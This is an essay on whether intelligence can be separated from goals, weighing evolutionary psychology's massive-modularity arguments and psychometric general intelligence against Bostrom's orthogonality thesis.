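# Evolved modules, general intelligence, and whether reasoning can be separated from its goals

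## The question: modules, general intelligence and goals

Evolutionary psychology studies the mind as a product of natural selection. Its leading researchers describe the human mind as a large collection of mechanisms, each of which evolved because it solved a problem our ancestors met repeatedly, such as choosing food or avoiding predators. This description fits poorly with a central finding of psychometrics, the science of mental testing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor is common to all the scores.

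Both bodies of work bear on whether intelligence can be separated from its goals. Animal intelligence evolved because it helped animals eat, mate and stay alive. It may be bound to those ends, so that intelligence can't exist apart from the goals it evolved with. Or evolution may have produced, at least in humans, a capacity to reason that can serve any end, including ends no animal ever had. The question matters in practice because the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that an artificial intelligence could be extremely capable and have almost any goal. Evolved minds are a natural place for people who doubt this to look for evidence.

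### Modules, strict and loose

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word "module" its strict meaning in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. The usual illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two horizontal lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in arrowheads that point in towards the line. The second line looks longer, even after a viewer has measured both with a ruler and found them equal. Whatever part of the visual system estimates length has no access to what the viewer has just learned. Fodor called this property informational encapsulation. While an encapsulated system works on its input, it can use only that input and its own private store of information.

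According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Fodor listed nine features of modules, of which encapsulation matters most. Modules are also fast (half a second or less), limited to one subject matter, and automatic, so a native English speaker cannot hear spoken English as mere noise. To count as a module, a system needs most of the nine features to a fair degree. Some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari hardly see the Müller-Lyer illusion, so childhood experience may well tune the system. That is compatible with Fodor's view, because an adult who sees the illusion still sees it after measuring the lines. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but that reasoning and planning were not, because anything a person knows may bear on what they should believe.

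Evolutionary psychologists use "module" more loosely, to mean a mental mechanism that natural selection has specialised for one function, whether or not it is closed to the rest of the mind. Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program*, trace this usage back to early artificial intelligence research, where a module was a program that performed a particular function. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, compare modules with parts of the body, since no single checklist of features fits skin, the liver and the aorta, yet each is specialised. An experiment showing that face recognition draws on a person's general knowledge would therefore be evidence against a Fodor module for faces, but not against a module in the broad sense.

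Massive modularity is the claim that the whole mind, including the parts that reason and plan, consists of modules in the broad sense. Its supporters argue mainly that specialised mechanisms outperform general ones, and its critics dispute both that premise and what follows from it. Versions of the claim differ in strength. Barrett and Kurzban mention some on which the mind is modular at every level. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, accepted the label if it meant that the brain contains many more evolved specialisations than most researchers had believed. They did not accept that every mechanism is closed to every other, or that the mind has no operations that apply to all kinds of content. The last point matters because a small amount of content-neutral reasoning might be all a mind needs to serve ends it did not evolve for.

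A mechanism's domain is the range of inputs it works on. A domain-specific mechanism works on only one kind of problem. Cosmides and Tooby (2002), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, give the example of newborns less than ten minutes old, who turn their eyes and heads towards face-like patterns and ignore scrambled versions. A domain-general mechanism works on problems of any kind. Their example is the logical rule *modus ponens*, which takes "if P then Q" together with P and yields Q. Because the rule works equally well for rain and wet ground or any other subject, it contains no information about any of them.

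### General intelligence

"General intelligence" has two meanings. In ordinary speech, and in much writing about artificial intelligence, it means an ability to solve many kinds of problems, including new ones. In psychometrics it means the general factor, or *g*, the single statistical factor that accounts for the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. *g* describes how people differ. It does not establish that each person has one all-purpose reasoning device, since the correlations could arise from parts that many specialised mechanisms share.

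Cosmides and Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, accept that people have general ability in the ordinary sense. They distinguish dedicated intelligence, which is well designed for a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which can also exploit facts that hold only at a particular place and time. A bison finds grass using mechanisms common to its whole species. A !Kung San hunter in southern Africa tips arrows with poison from the larva of one local beetle, and no mechanism can have evolved specifically for that beetle and those arrows. Cosmides and Tooby regard this kind of improvisation as real and deeply puzzling. They propose that it arises from many dedicated mechanisms working together, along with further machinery that tracks where and when each piece of information holds.

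### Fitness, drives and final goals

Fitness is success in passing on genes, either through one's own offspring or through relatives who carry copies of the same genes. Under natural selection, traits persist or disappear according to their effect on fitness. An adaptive problem is a condition that most of a species' ancestors faced over many generations, and whose solution increased their reproduction, even if indirectly.

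An evolved drive, such as hunger or fear of snakes, is a motive that reliably develops in a species because it raised fitness in the past. It need not raise fitness now. Tooby and colleagues point out that children in American cities often develop fears of snakes, spiders and the dark, but seldom of cars, stoves or stairs.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. If someone saves money for a boat only to go fishing, fishing may be a final goal, and the money and the boat are instrumental. Evolved drives supply many final goals, but fitness itself is seldom one of them. For example, a hungry person wants to eat whether or not they know about genes.

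### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the orthogonality thesis its name and standard formulation. The thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Bostrom called them "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more ...". Bostrom's examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi.

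Whether intelligence can be separated from goals depends largely on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for something like skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which does not include good judgement about which ends are worth having. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that such a man could still plan superbly, and so be highly intelligent in the relevant sense.

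The words "more or less" and "in principle" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a machine the goal they wanted. Bostrom even expects evolved creatures to want similar things. An intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury, predators and offspring because it evolved, whereas an artificial mind need care about none of these.

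### The argument from evolved minds

Someone who takes the evolutionary picture of the mind seriously might argue against Bostrom as follows.

1. Evolved intelligence is a set of mechanisms, and natural selection built each of them for one adaptive problem.
2. Each mechanism carries its own standard of success.
3. So an evolved mind contains no free-standing intelligence that one could detach from its goals and join to another goal.
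4. Evolved minds are the only intelligences we know, so what we know about intelligence counts against the orthogonality thesis.

Cosmides and Tooby defend steps 1 and 2 with a thought experiment about an engineer who designs a model woman and gives her only standards for choosing nutritious food. Asked to find a mate, she would pick a pizza or a bar of chocolate. They conclude that a mind needs at least one separate program for each area of life in which success means something different in kind, and they think there may be hundreds or thousands of such areas. Tooby and colleagues offer a reason for step 3, arguing that a mechanism that values something must also be able to recognise it, so knowledge and motivation cannot sit in wholly separate systems.

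Critics of Bostrom have reached a conclusion close to step 4 by other routes. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that pure rationality can be separated from emotions and cultural biases, and that human intelligence looks like one tightly integrated system. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), stories about a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate.

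Prominent defenders of the modular mind do not accept the argument's conclusion. Neither the psychologist Steven Pinker nor Tooby thought that modules settle what an artificial mind must want. In *We're told to fear robots*, Pinker (2018) describes intelligence as a collection of gadgets for pursuing various goals in various domains, which is close to step 1. Yet he holds that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", and that reasoning comes bundled with a wish to dominate in *Homo sapiens* only because natural selection is a competitive process. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) denied that there could be any master algorithm for general intelligence, arguing that a program that makes its owner clever about one thing makes its owner stupid about others. But he also described the machines of the time as brilliant teachers without desires, and thought it would be insane to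 give them any.

The evolutionary account also has a weak point, which Cosmides and Tooby identify themselves. A creature that improvises has to pursue intermediate goals that bring no reward of their own, as when Zorro, the masked swordsman of popular fiction, plays the fool to hide his identity. A system that can work out how to reach goals of that sort will, as a by-product, be able to work out how to reach a great many arbitrary ones. Natural selection then has to keep the ability tied to adaptive goals. That would hardly be a problem if the ability and the goals were inseparable, so the passage casts doubt on step 3 for humans, even if it holds for ticks and bison.

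Evolutionary theory offers reasons to believe step 1, and two kinds of data test it. The first comes from experiments on whether people reason much better about some subjects than about others when the problems have the same logical form, as they should if reasoning consists of specialised mechanisms. The second is test scores, which point to a factor common to all mental abilities. At first sight, a collection of independent mechanisms would not produce such a factor. Step 2 depends more on argument than on data, chiefly on arguments about where a mind's standards of success could come from if evolution did not build them in.

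Step 3 allows more direct tests. An experimenter can let an animal learn something while it is hungry and then see whether it can use that knowledge once it wants something else. People in modern societies offer a looser test, since they apply abilities that evolved among foragers to pursuits that no forager had. An engineer can test a trained artificial system more directly still, by changing its goal and checking whether its abilities survive. Such systems also weaken step 4's premise that evolved minds are the only intelligences we know, though step 4 still raises the problem of generalizing from a narrow sample. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop at which Mitchell spoke, contains a cautious version of this worry, that it would be hasty to assume human goals and biases are mere quirks of our design when any generally intelligent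 system might need them to some degree.

### Three separations

Arguments on this subject often go wrong by running together three different ways in which goals might come apart from something else.

An organism can achieve its goals without increasing its fitness. Humans like sweet things, very probably because sweetness was a good sign of energy in the foods our ancestors ate. Diet soda provides the sweetness with almost none of the energy. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of a male robin that attacks a tuft of red feathers as if it were a rival.

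A mind's reasoning can be separated from any particular goal of that mind. A strong chess player may want to beat a colleague on Monday and to lose to a six-year-old on Tuesday without the child noticing. The player pursues these opposite goals with the same understanding of what each move leads to.

Bostrom argues that, across all possible minds, any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Similarly, two navigation apps can be equally good at working out routes even if one looks for the quickest way home and the other looks for the way that passes the most advertisers.

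Evidence for one of these need not be evidence for another. The soda drinker's behavior no longer serves fitness, but an evolved taste still drives it. In Cosmides and Tooby's account, a tick drops from its tree when it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off, and the circuit that makes it drop contains no representation of a goal. A tick that dropped onto a rag soaked in the acid would be acting against its fitness, but it would have no reasoning that could be separated from a goal.

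Even if step 3 of the numbered argument were true of every animal, and none could use what it knows to pursue a new final goal, the orthogonality thesis could still be true. The thesis requires only that, for almost any goal, some capable mind could exist with that goal built in from the start, not that any mind could exchange its goals. To get from step 3 to step 4, a critic needs a reason to think that the range of goals is narrow for intelligence in general, not just for the creatures that natural selection happened to produce.

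## Theoretical arguments that the whole mind is made of modules

Step 1 of the argument against Bostrom treats evolved intelligence as a set of mechanisms that natural selection built one problem at a time. Researchers cannot observe these mechanisms directly and have to infer them, as Villena (2023) points out in *Massive Modularity*. The data on how people reason and plan fit more than one account of the mechanisms involved. Supporters of massive modularity have therefore relied heavily on general arguments about how evolution works and what a brain can compute in the time it has.

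### Specialists against generalists

Cosmides and Tooby gave the best-known of these arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays it out in four steps.

1. Natural selection produced the human mind.
2. To survive and reproduce, our ancestors had to solve certain problems again and again, such as finding food, shelter and mates.
3. Modules solve such problems faster, more efficiently and more reliably than general-purpose systems do, so selection would have favoured a mind made up of modules.
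4. So the human mind is probably massively modular.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes steps 1 and 2, so the argument depends on step 3. Cosmides and Tooby defend it partly by analogy. A carpenter keeps both a saw and a screwdriver, and the body has one organ for pumping blood and another for removing poisons, because a single device would do both jobs badly. A specialised mechanism can also have built-in assumptions about its problem. When an animal falls ill, the cause could be anything it saw, heard, touched or ate that day. The mechanism that produces food aversions assumes that the nausea came from something eaten recently, and more likely from an unfamiliar food than a familiar one.

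A mechanism without such assumptions has far more possibilities to consider. If a creature can do any of ten things at each moment, it has a million sequences to compare when it thinks six moves ahead and a trillion when it thinks twelve moves ahead. Computer scientists call this growth combinatorial explosion, and Cosmides and Tooby argue that it cripples any mechanism that achieves generality by leaving out information about particular subjects. A single mechanism also could not apply the same helpful assumptions everywhere. For example, assuming that a thing acts on its beliefs and desires helps predict what a neighbour will do, but not how a boulder will move.

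These points make a good case that a mind needs a great deal of information about particular subjects, but a weaker case that it must keep that information in separate mechanisms. The philosopher Richard Samuels proposed an alternative, in which a small number of general-purpose devices have access to a library of specialised programs. The same system would think about an upset stomach using stored information about food, and about an insult using stored information about people. With the right assumptions available, it need not be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities. Cosmides and Tooby cite infants of two and a half months who show surprise when one solid object seems to pass through another. This is evidence that people start life with assumptions about objects, but it fits a library partly stocked by evolution as well as it fits a module for objects. The difference matters for Bostrom's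 thesis, since a general reasoner could use its library in pursuit of any goal.

Samuels's proposal also shows that step 3 compares too few designs. Villena calls the choice between many modules and one all-purpose device a false dilemma. Selection keeps whichever available variant leaves the most descendants, even if a better design is conceivable, and it often gives an old part a new job. The philosophers Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules* (2004), give the example of feathers, which first kept animals warm and only later helped them fly. Several mechanisms can also share one job. People judge depth from the difference between their two eyes' images, from which objects block others, and from changes in texture, using mechanisms that are at least partly distinct. Showing that our ancestors had to do something therefore does not show that they had a single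 mechanism for doing it.

It is also unclear how to count adaptive problems. Choosing a mate could be one problem or several, such as judging health, status and whether someone will stay. Philosophers of biology call this the grain problem. Cosmides and Tooby treat two problems as distinct when success in one differs in kind from success in the other. This test separates choosing food from choosing mates, but it is less helpful for dividing up mate choice itself.

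Woodward and Cowie also question whether specialized mechanisms would have outperformed general ones in the conditions our ancestors faced. Which design does better depends on how much the environment varies, how harmful each kind of mistake is, and how many resources it takes to build the mechanisms. Early hominids seem to have lived through highly unstable climates and social conditions, which would have favored creatures that could learn new things within a lifetime. So step 3 is most plausible for problems that stayed the same for a very long time, such as working out which food caused an illness. It is much less plausible for reasoning and planning, which are most useful when conditions change and whose modularity is the main point of dispute.

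### The arguments from design and from animals

The philosopher Peter Carruthers deliberately uses a loose definition of a module in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection* (2004), the essay that Woodward and Cowie were answering. He defines it as a working part that could be isolated from the rest, as in a hi-fi system where the buyer can have the tape deck without the CD player. His 2006 book gives the fullest defence of the view that the whole mind is made of modules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the book's three main arguments are from design, from animals and from computational tractability.

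The argument from design begins with the fact that evolution builds complex organisms through many small changes. Selection can improve one part only if the change does not wreck the others. A complex organism must therefore consist of parts that selection can modify separately, each with its own function. The mind is a complex product of evolution, so it probably has this organisation too. Villena traces the reasoning to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1962 that complex systems which evolved from simpler ones will be hierarchies of nearly independent parts.

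Woodward and Cowie reply that many traits cannot change separately. Selection can alter skin colour and leave the rest of the body much as it was, but it cannot do the same with the number of lungs, because the genes and developmental processes that produce two lungs also produce the body's left-right symmetry. Parts of the brain may be more like lungs than like skin colour. Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington reported in 1995 that, across species, the sizes of brain structures change together predictably as the whole brain grows. If so, selection may be unable to enlarge a region used to detect cheats without also enlarging the region used to recognise faces. The finding does not refute the argument from design, because selection might still rewire a region without changing its size. But it does show that the argument's assumption of separate modification needs evidence.

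The argument's conclusion is also weaker than massive modularity in any demanding sense. As Villena notes, a system can consist of nearly independent parts even if none of them works on only one subject or is closed to the rest. The heart is a distinct organ with its own function, and it supplies every tissue in the body. A general reasoning system could be a distinct part of the mind in the same way.

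Carruthers never states the argument from animals explicitly, but Robert Wilson reconstructed it in 2008. It holds that animal minds are massively modular, that human minds are animal minds with small additions, and that human minds are therefore probably massively modular. Wilson objects that many small additions can together remove a feature even if no single one does, just as a village can grow into a city even though no single new house makes it one. The first premise is also doubtful, because according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers's evidence for it shows mainly that animals' learning mechanisms are domain-specific, and a mechanism can be domain-specific without being a module in the sense the book defines.

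One of Carruthers's own examples shows that a mechanism specialised in what it works out can produce results that serve more than one goal. A desert ant keeps track of where it is by combining the distance and direction of each stretch of its journey. It might register that food lies 44.64 metres from the nest on a certain bearing, and it can use this information to carry food straight home or to go straight back for more. Bees use similar information to tell other bees where the food is.

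### The argument from computational tractability

Fodor and Carruthers both thought that a mind that could draw on everything it knew would be very hard to explain as a computer, but they reached opposite conclusions.

Fodor's conclusion follows from what he meant by a module. Besides being closed to outside information, fast, automatic and limited to one subject, Fodor's modules have five further features:

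- People have little or no conscious access to the steps between input and output. Someone who hears a sentence is aware of its meaning, but not of the analysis that produced it.
- The outputs are "shallow". Vision may classify something as a dog or a chair, but not as a proton.
- They run on fixed brain circuits.
- They break down in characteristic ways, as when brain damage takes away the ability to recognise faces and spares other abilities.
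- They develop on a characteristic schedule, as with children's first words at about twelve months.

Fodor's argument that reasoning cannot fit this description has five steps.

1. Central systems, the ones that reason and plan, settle what a person believes.
2. Anything a person knows may bear on what they should believe, and how well supported a belief is depends on their beliefs as a whole.
3. A system that is closed to information held elsewhere cannot settle beliefs in this way.
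4. Modules are closed to information held elsewhere.
5. So central systems are not modules.

Fodor named the two halves of step 2. He called belief "isotropic" because any fact may turn out to be relevant to any other. If a neighbour who normally commutes is at home at noon, the explanation may lie in a rail strike, a public holiday or a cough the day before. He also called belief "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because how simple or plausible an idea is depends on everything else a person believes. A conspiracy theory may fit every known fact about one event and still be a bad explanation, because accepting it would mean giving up too many other beliefs.

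Fodor modeled step 2 on scientific reasoning. Carruthers objects that science is a public activity of many people and a poor guide to what goes on in one person's head. This weakens the analogy, but the argument needs only the claim that everyday belief draws on a wide range of information, which is hard to deny. Fodor expected cognitive science to explain little of central thought, because he held that scientists can make progress on systems they can study in isolation and that central thought is not such a system.

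Carruthers reversed this argument. He starts from the premise that the mind works by computation, and argues that all its computations must be feasible because a brain has limited time and energy. No process could feasibly search everything a person knows, so every mental process must be cut off from much of what the rest of the mind contains. He concludes that the mind must consist of modules. His modules are less cut off than Fodor's, since they can use some, but not all, of the information elsewhere in the mind.

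Samuels found the flaw in this reasoning, which is that a process can have access to everything without searching all of it. A general reasoner could follow a few promising leads and then stop. Feasible computation therefore requires an economical search, and a closed mechanism is only one way to get it. Villena explains that Carruthers's modules are themselves partly isolated because they use search shortcuts and stopping rules. But a general reasoner that used these would then be a module too. On that reading, the mind may well consist wholly of modules, but it remains open whether any of them is limited to one subject.

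Carruthers also appealed to the state of artificial intelligence in 2004. Nearly everyone in the field assumed modular designs, and large undivided neural networks had succeeded mainly at recognising patterns. Artificial intelligence now provides evidence against his argument. A large language model is a single network trained on text about many subjects, and it can use chemistry to answer a question about cookery. Training may well produce specialised parts inside it, but its designers did not have to build one for each subject.

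### How a modular mind could solve new problems

People play chess, draft contracts and repair engines, although humans did not evolve specifically to do any of these things. Massive modularists explain this in three main ways.

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber distinguishes a module's proper domain, the inputs it evolved to handle, from its actual domain, the inputs that now trigger it. A mechanism for recognising faces also responds to cartoons and to the fronts of some cars. This distinction explains why evolved mechanisms respond to new things, but not why people so often handle new things well. In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) quote two critics, Chiappe and Gardner, who argue that a new situation may happen to trigger a module whose response suits it, but that people can't rely on this and sometimes have to think a problem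 through.

Cosmides and Tooby's notion of improvisational intelligence is meant to address that difficulty. An adaptation can evolve only if it exploits something that held across a species' range for many generations, whereas improvisation exploits facts that hold here and now. They suspect that nobody has a full account of how such adaptations could have produced improvisation.

Cosmides and Tooby's partial answer is that many dedicated mechanisms work together, and each can narrow the possibilities for the others. Content-neutral rules of inference, weak by themselves, then become useful. The mind can treat a new situation as a new combination of familiar elements. The same man can be a physical object, an animal, someone with beliefs, a son or a possible mate, and each description supports its own inferences. Cosmides and Tooby infer that improvisation should stall when the elements themselves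 are new, and they think it does.

The other part of the answer is a system that tracks where and when each piece of information is true. "The mushrooms are edible" may be true here but dangerously false three miles away. Bo may believe that his arrows are back at camp when someone has stolen them, and knowing his belief helps to predict where he will go but not to find the arrows. Cosmides and Tooby propose that the mind attaches markers to such information to record its limits, and they call the whole system "scope syntax". It also allows people to reason about things that have not happened. Someone can imagine leaving a knife at the edge of the counter, work out that the baby would reach for it, and keep the imagined injury separate from memories of real events.

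Cosmides and Tooby hold that ideas in the human mind interact to a degree unknown in other animals, so the modules they propose are not isolated from one another. For example, inferences that evolved for making stone tools also apply to bone, and a hunter's knowledge of bison anatomy affects how they make a tool for hunting bison. Cosmides and Tooby admit that such interactions are easier to identify than to explain.

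Carruthers suggests that language combines the results of different modules. In his view, the language faculty is itself a module, but it must receive the results of other modules, since people can talk about them, and grammar lets a speaker join almost any ideas in one sentence. The evidence comes from navigation experiments. After experimenters show rats food in one corner of a rectangular box and then disorient them, the rats search equally often in the correct corner and in the opposite one, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls. They do so even if a strong smell or pattern on one wall could tell them which corner is right. Children under about six make the same mistake in a room with one coloured wall. So do adults who have to repeat speech as they hear it, but not adults who have to repeat a complicated rhythm, which suggests that the cause is the demand on language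 and not just distraction. This is evidence that language helps people combine two kinds of information about a room, but much more would be needed to show that it plays this role in all human thought.

Woodward and Cowie pose a dilemma for any such account. If the modules pass their results along in a fixed order, no single order would suit all the varied decisions people make. If instead one module collects the others' results, judges which of them matter, chooses a goal and works out how to reach it, that module would in effect be Fodor's central system, and the problem of searching through everything would return. Woodward and Cowie concede that they cannot explain how people manage this either. Carruthers lists unsolved problems for the language proposal, including how people reason from the combined thoughts and how they invent wholly new ones, but argues that rival theories have worse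 problems.

### The dispute about levels of analysis

Pietraszewski and Wertz think that the two sides have been talking past each other for nearly forty years. They distinguish three levels of describing a mind. The intentional level describes a person who sees, wants and decides, the functional level describes only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs by rules, and the implementational level describes cells and chemicals. In the same way, one can describe vanilla ice cream by its taste, the structure of the vanillin molecule or the physics of the molecule's particles, and it would be a mistake to complain that a drawing of the molecule leaves out the taste.

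Pietraszewski and Wertz read Fodor as working at the intentional level. His modules are cut off from what the organism as a whole knows, which makes sense only if all of that knowledge comes together somewhere, in effect in a "you" inside the head. There is no such place at the functional level, where evolutionary psychologists work. Every mechanism at that level, including those that do the reasoning, receives some inputs and not others, so being closed off cannot distinguish modules from anything else. Massive modularity then means only that the mind consists of evolved functions, their by-products and random noise, which Pietraszewski and Wertz call "boringly axiomatic". They recommend dropping the word "module" altogether.

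The philosopher Jonathan Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, accepts that the word "module" has caused confusion but denies that the whole debate rests on that confusion. Many writers on both sides use the word to mean something domain-specific. Barrett and Kurzban, for example, define modules by function and then infer that each will accept only certain kinds of information. Whether a mechanism accepts only certain inputs is a question about its function, so the two sides can disagree about it at the same level. Egeland also mentions another reading of Fodor, on which he denied that anyone could fully explain central thought in functional terms. That claim too would directly contradict the evolutionary psychologists.

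Nor does it follow from the theory of natural selection that mechanisms must be domain-specific. Egeland makes this point with the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a trait. In a simplified form it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the value of the trait, w is fitness, a bar marks an average, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far fitness and the trait go together. Suppose that half a population has some mental ability (z = 1) and averages three offspring each, and that the other half lacks it (z = 0) and averages one. Average fitness is 2 and the covariance is 0.5, so the average value of z rises by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. The calculation is the same whether the ability is a fear of snakes or a talent for learning from any kind of evidence.

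Egeland adds that Pietraszewski and Wertz switch between two claims, that massive modularity is a trivial consequence of Darwin's theory and that content-neutral designs cannot solve the problems organisms face. The second claim could be false, and only data, such as the correlations among people's test scores, can settle it. Daniel Nettle and Thom Scott-Phillips, whom Egeland cites, made a related objection in 2023. They argued that evolutionary theorists may have good reasons to distinguish the problem of cooperation from that of finding a mate, but nothing guarantees that the mind has a separate mechanism for each.

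Villena also rejects the idea that the dispute is purely verbal, and proposes treating massive modularity as a way of finding hypotheses. A researcher picks a problem that our ancestors probably faced, imagines a mechanism that would have solved it and derives a surprising prediction. For example, researchers who hypothesized that anger evolved as a means of bargaining for better treatment predicted that people would be less angry at someone who harmed them if that person gained a great deal by it, and the prediction held. That result supports the hypothesis about anger, but it does not show that the whole mind consists of modules.

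Pietraszewski and Wertz are right that showing that people can reason about anything does not refute functional specialisation. But the more important question for Bostrom's thesis is whether some mechanism can take in information of every kind, and Egeland is right that theory has not settled this.

### Modules and goals

In the broad sense, a module needs only a function, and working out how to get what one wants is a function. Carruthers describes a simple module that does this. If an animal's strongest current desire is for water, the module looks for a belief about how to get water, such as that going to the river would lead to it. It then checks whether the animal can go to the river from where it is. If not, the module looks for something that would make that possible, and repeats this until it finds something the animal can do now. If it finds nothing within a fixed number of steps,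 it moves on to the next strongest desire.

Nothing in this procedure refers to water, so if the strongest desire were for shade, the module would do the same thing with different beliefs. In Carruthers's account, the desires come from other modules, each of which evolved to produce a certain kind of desire. Every part of this mind is therefore a module, but its planning is separable from any particular goal. Carruthers thinks human planning is more complex, since people can reason in far more ways than this, but the added freedom hardly ties planning more closely to particular goals.

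A massively modular mind could also consist of thousands of circuits like the tick's, each linking one cue to one response. Such a mind might cope very well in the environment where it evolved, and it would contain no planning separable from its goals. Step 1 of the argument against Bostrom is as true of this mind as of the one Carruthers describes, so it does not support step 3, which says that an evolved mind has no free-standing intelligence to detach. Rejecting massive modularity would not settle the question either, because a general reasoner with a library might still have drives that its reasoning could never change. To reach step 3, Cosmides and Tooby need their further claim that knowledge and motivation cannot be wholly separate. On this view, what an animal knows about food, for example, already includes a standard for what is good to eat.

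## The argument that goals are built into what a mind knows

Tooby and colleagues defend this view with a four-step argument about what a mind could learn. They are replying to opponents who held that people acquire both knowledge and values through general-purpose learning, which starts with no information about any particular subject.

1. The senses carry no information about how good or bad anything is, so a learner that starts with no values can never acquire any.
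2. Success in one area of life differs in kind from success in another, so a mind must start with several independent standards.
3. A standard affects behaviour only if the mind can recognise the things it applies to, so every evolved drive brings concepts with it.
4. Knowing and wanting therefore cannot belong to separate systems.

If the argument works, it gives Bostrom's critics the reason they lacked for thinking that none of an evolved mind's reasoning could serve a different goal.

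### Why experience alone cannot supply values

In 1740, the philosopher David Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is. Tooby and colleagues apply this to learning. A child can see that a fruit is red, and can learn that red fruit is usually sweet, but neither fact makes sweetness worth having. They point out that a parent treats an infant as something to care for, while a predator treats the same infant as something to eat, a parasite as somewhere to live, and a passing animal as something to walk around. The infant looks and sounds the same to all of them, so the difference must lie in their brains.

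Tooby and colleagues chose values as their example to avoid an objection that Noam Chomsky had faced. Chomsky had argued that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar because the speech they hear is too poor a guide to it. Many researchers remained unconvinced, since speech does seem to contain the patterns of grammar and a better general learner might yet find them. That objection does not apply to values if values are not in the environment at all.

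Learning from rewards does not avoid the problem. A child who wants sweets can come to want coins because coins buy sweets, but something had to make sweets rewarding in the first place. Tooby and colleagues accept that people derive many values this way. They think the real dispute is about how many values a mind must start with.

Tooby and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that children get their values mainly from other people. People's interests conflict, so anyone who adopted the values of those around them would often serve rivals. Observers also see what a person chose but not what they gave up, and the choice may not reveal the motive. A neighbour who walks to the river at noon may want fish, cool water or time alone. Finally, some motives develop even when everyone nearby discourages them. Children refuse the food their parents urge on them, and teenagers at religious schools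 often don't adopt the school's attitude to premarital sex.

These are good reasons to think that some motives develop without teaching, but they do not show that most do. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, note that people are highly prone to copy the majority and the prestigious, and that they copy goals as well as techniques. Hume's point still holds, because a child who copies must already be disposed to copy. But a disposition to want whatever respected people want would be a very small set of starting motives, and it could lead to almost any goal that a society admired.

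Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can also draw on Hume. Bostrom notes that Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone can support the thesis, although the thesis does not depend on it. If no amount of information about the world settles what to value, two minds could have the same information and value quite different things. The infant and its four visitors come close to illustrating Bostrom's thesis. Tooby and colleagues have shown that something must supply an animal's first values, and natural selection did so. This part of their argument does not limit which values a mind could have if something else supplied them.

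One can accept Hume's point and still hold that knowledge and values are fused in real brains. The words and tune of a song are independent, but a recording of a singer contains both in a single track. Whether brains are like that depends on the later steps of the argument.

### How many standards a mind needs

Tooby and colleagues reject the idea that a mind could start with one value and derive all the others from it. They imagine a program that chooses food for its kindness, and friends for their flavour and the calories to be had from eating them. They see no more basic standard from which an animal could derive the right standards for choosing food and friends.

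The same reasoning helps to count a mind's basic values, because a value that people can derive from other values need not be built in. People don't need a separate desire to walk, because walking gets them to things they want. They do need some way of weighing effort, since the same person will walk ten feet for a reward but not ten miles. Choosing food alone seems to require many built-in standards, including responses to salt, sweetness, bitterness and the smell of rot. Tooby and colleagues admit that psychologists have made little progress towards a full list of basic values.

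An animal cannot guide its choices by fitness, the obvious candidate for a single standard. The effect of a meal or a mate on its number of descendants appears long after the choice, if it is ever visible. Animals therefore had to evolve proxies for fitness, and it is hard to see how one proxy could guide the choice of both food and mates.

The case for several built-in standards is strong, but that does not mean each standard has its own reasoning. A company can have separate targets for sales, safety and legal compliance, and one planning department that works toward all of them.

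### Snakes and free riders

For selection to make an animal prefer being far from snakes to being near them, the animal must have some way of picking snakes out. Tooby and colleagues count this as a concept of a snake, even if it begins as little more than a response to a certain shape and movement. Experience can fill in the rest. They break the human snake-avoidance system down into several parts:

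- One part labels something in view as a snake, from how it looks and moves.
- Another estimates the distance between the snake and whatever the person wants to protect, such as a child. Many other systems use the same estimate.
- A third turns distance into a degree of badness, so that farther away is better. This conversion is specific to snakes.
- Connections to planning and emotion allow the result to affect what the person does. Fear, for example, changes the person's attention, hormones and heart rate to suit what is likely to come next.
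- A further part adjusts the strength of the reaction. Fear probably fades slowly if snakes do no harm, and rises sharply after an injury. It also rises after seeing another member of the species react fearfully to a snake, though the same display towards a rabbit does not produce a fear of rabbits.

Tooby and colleagues conclude that no designer could have one process handle the snake, the child and the distance and another handle the valuation. The system would be useless if any of these parts were missing, but that doesn't make them inseparable. A thermostat needs both a thermometer and a set temperature, yet turning the dial doesn't change the thermometer. By their own account, the distance estimate serves many purposes and a distinct part converts it into badness. A snake collector could spot snakes and judge distances equally well, but have a conversion that makes nearer better. Ordinary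 adjustments of fear also change how bad a nearby snake seems without changing the person's ability to recognise one.

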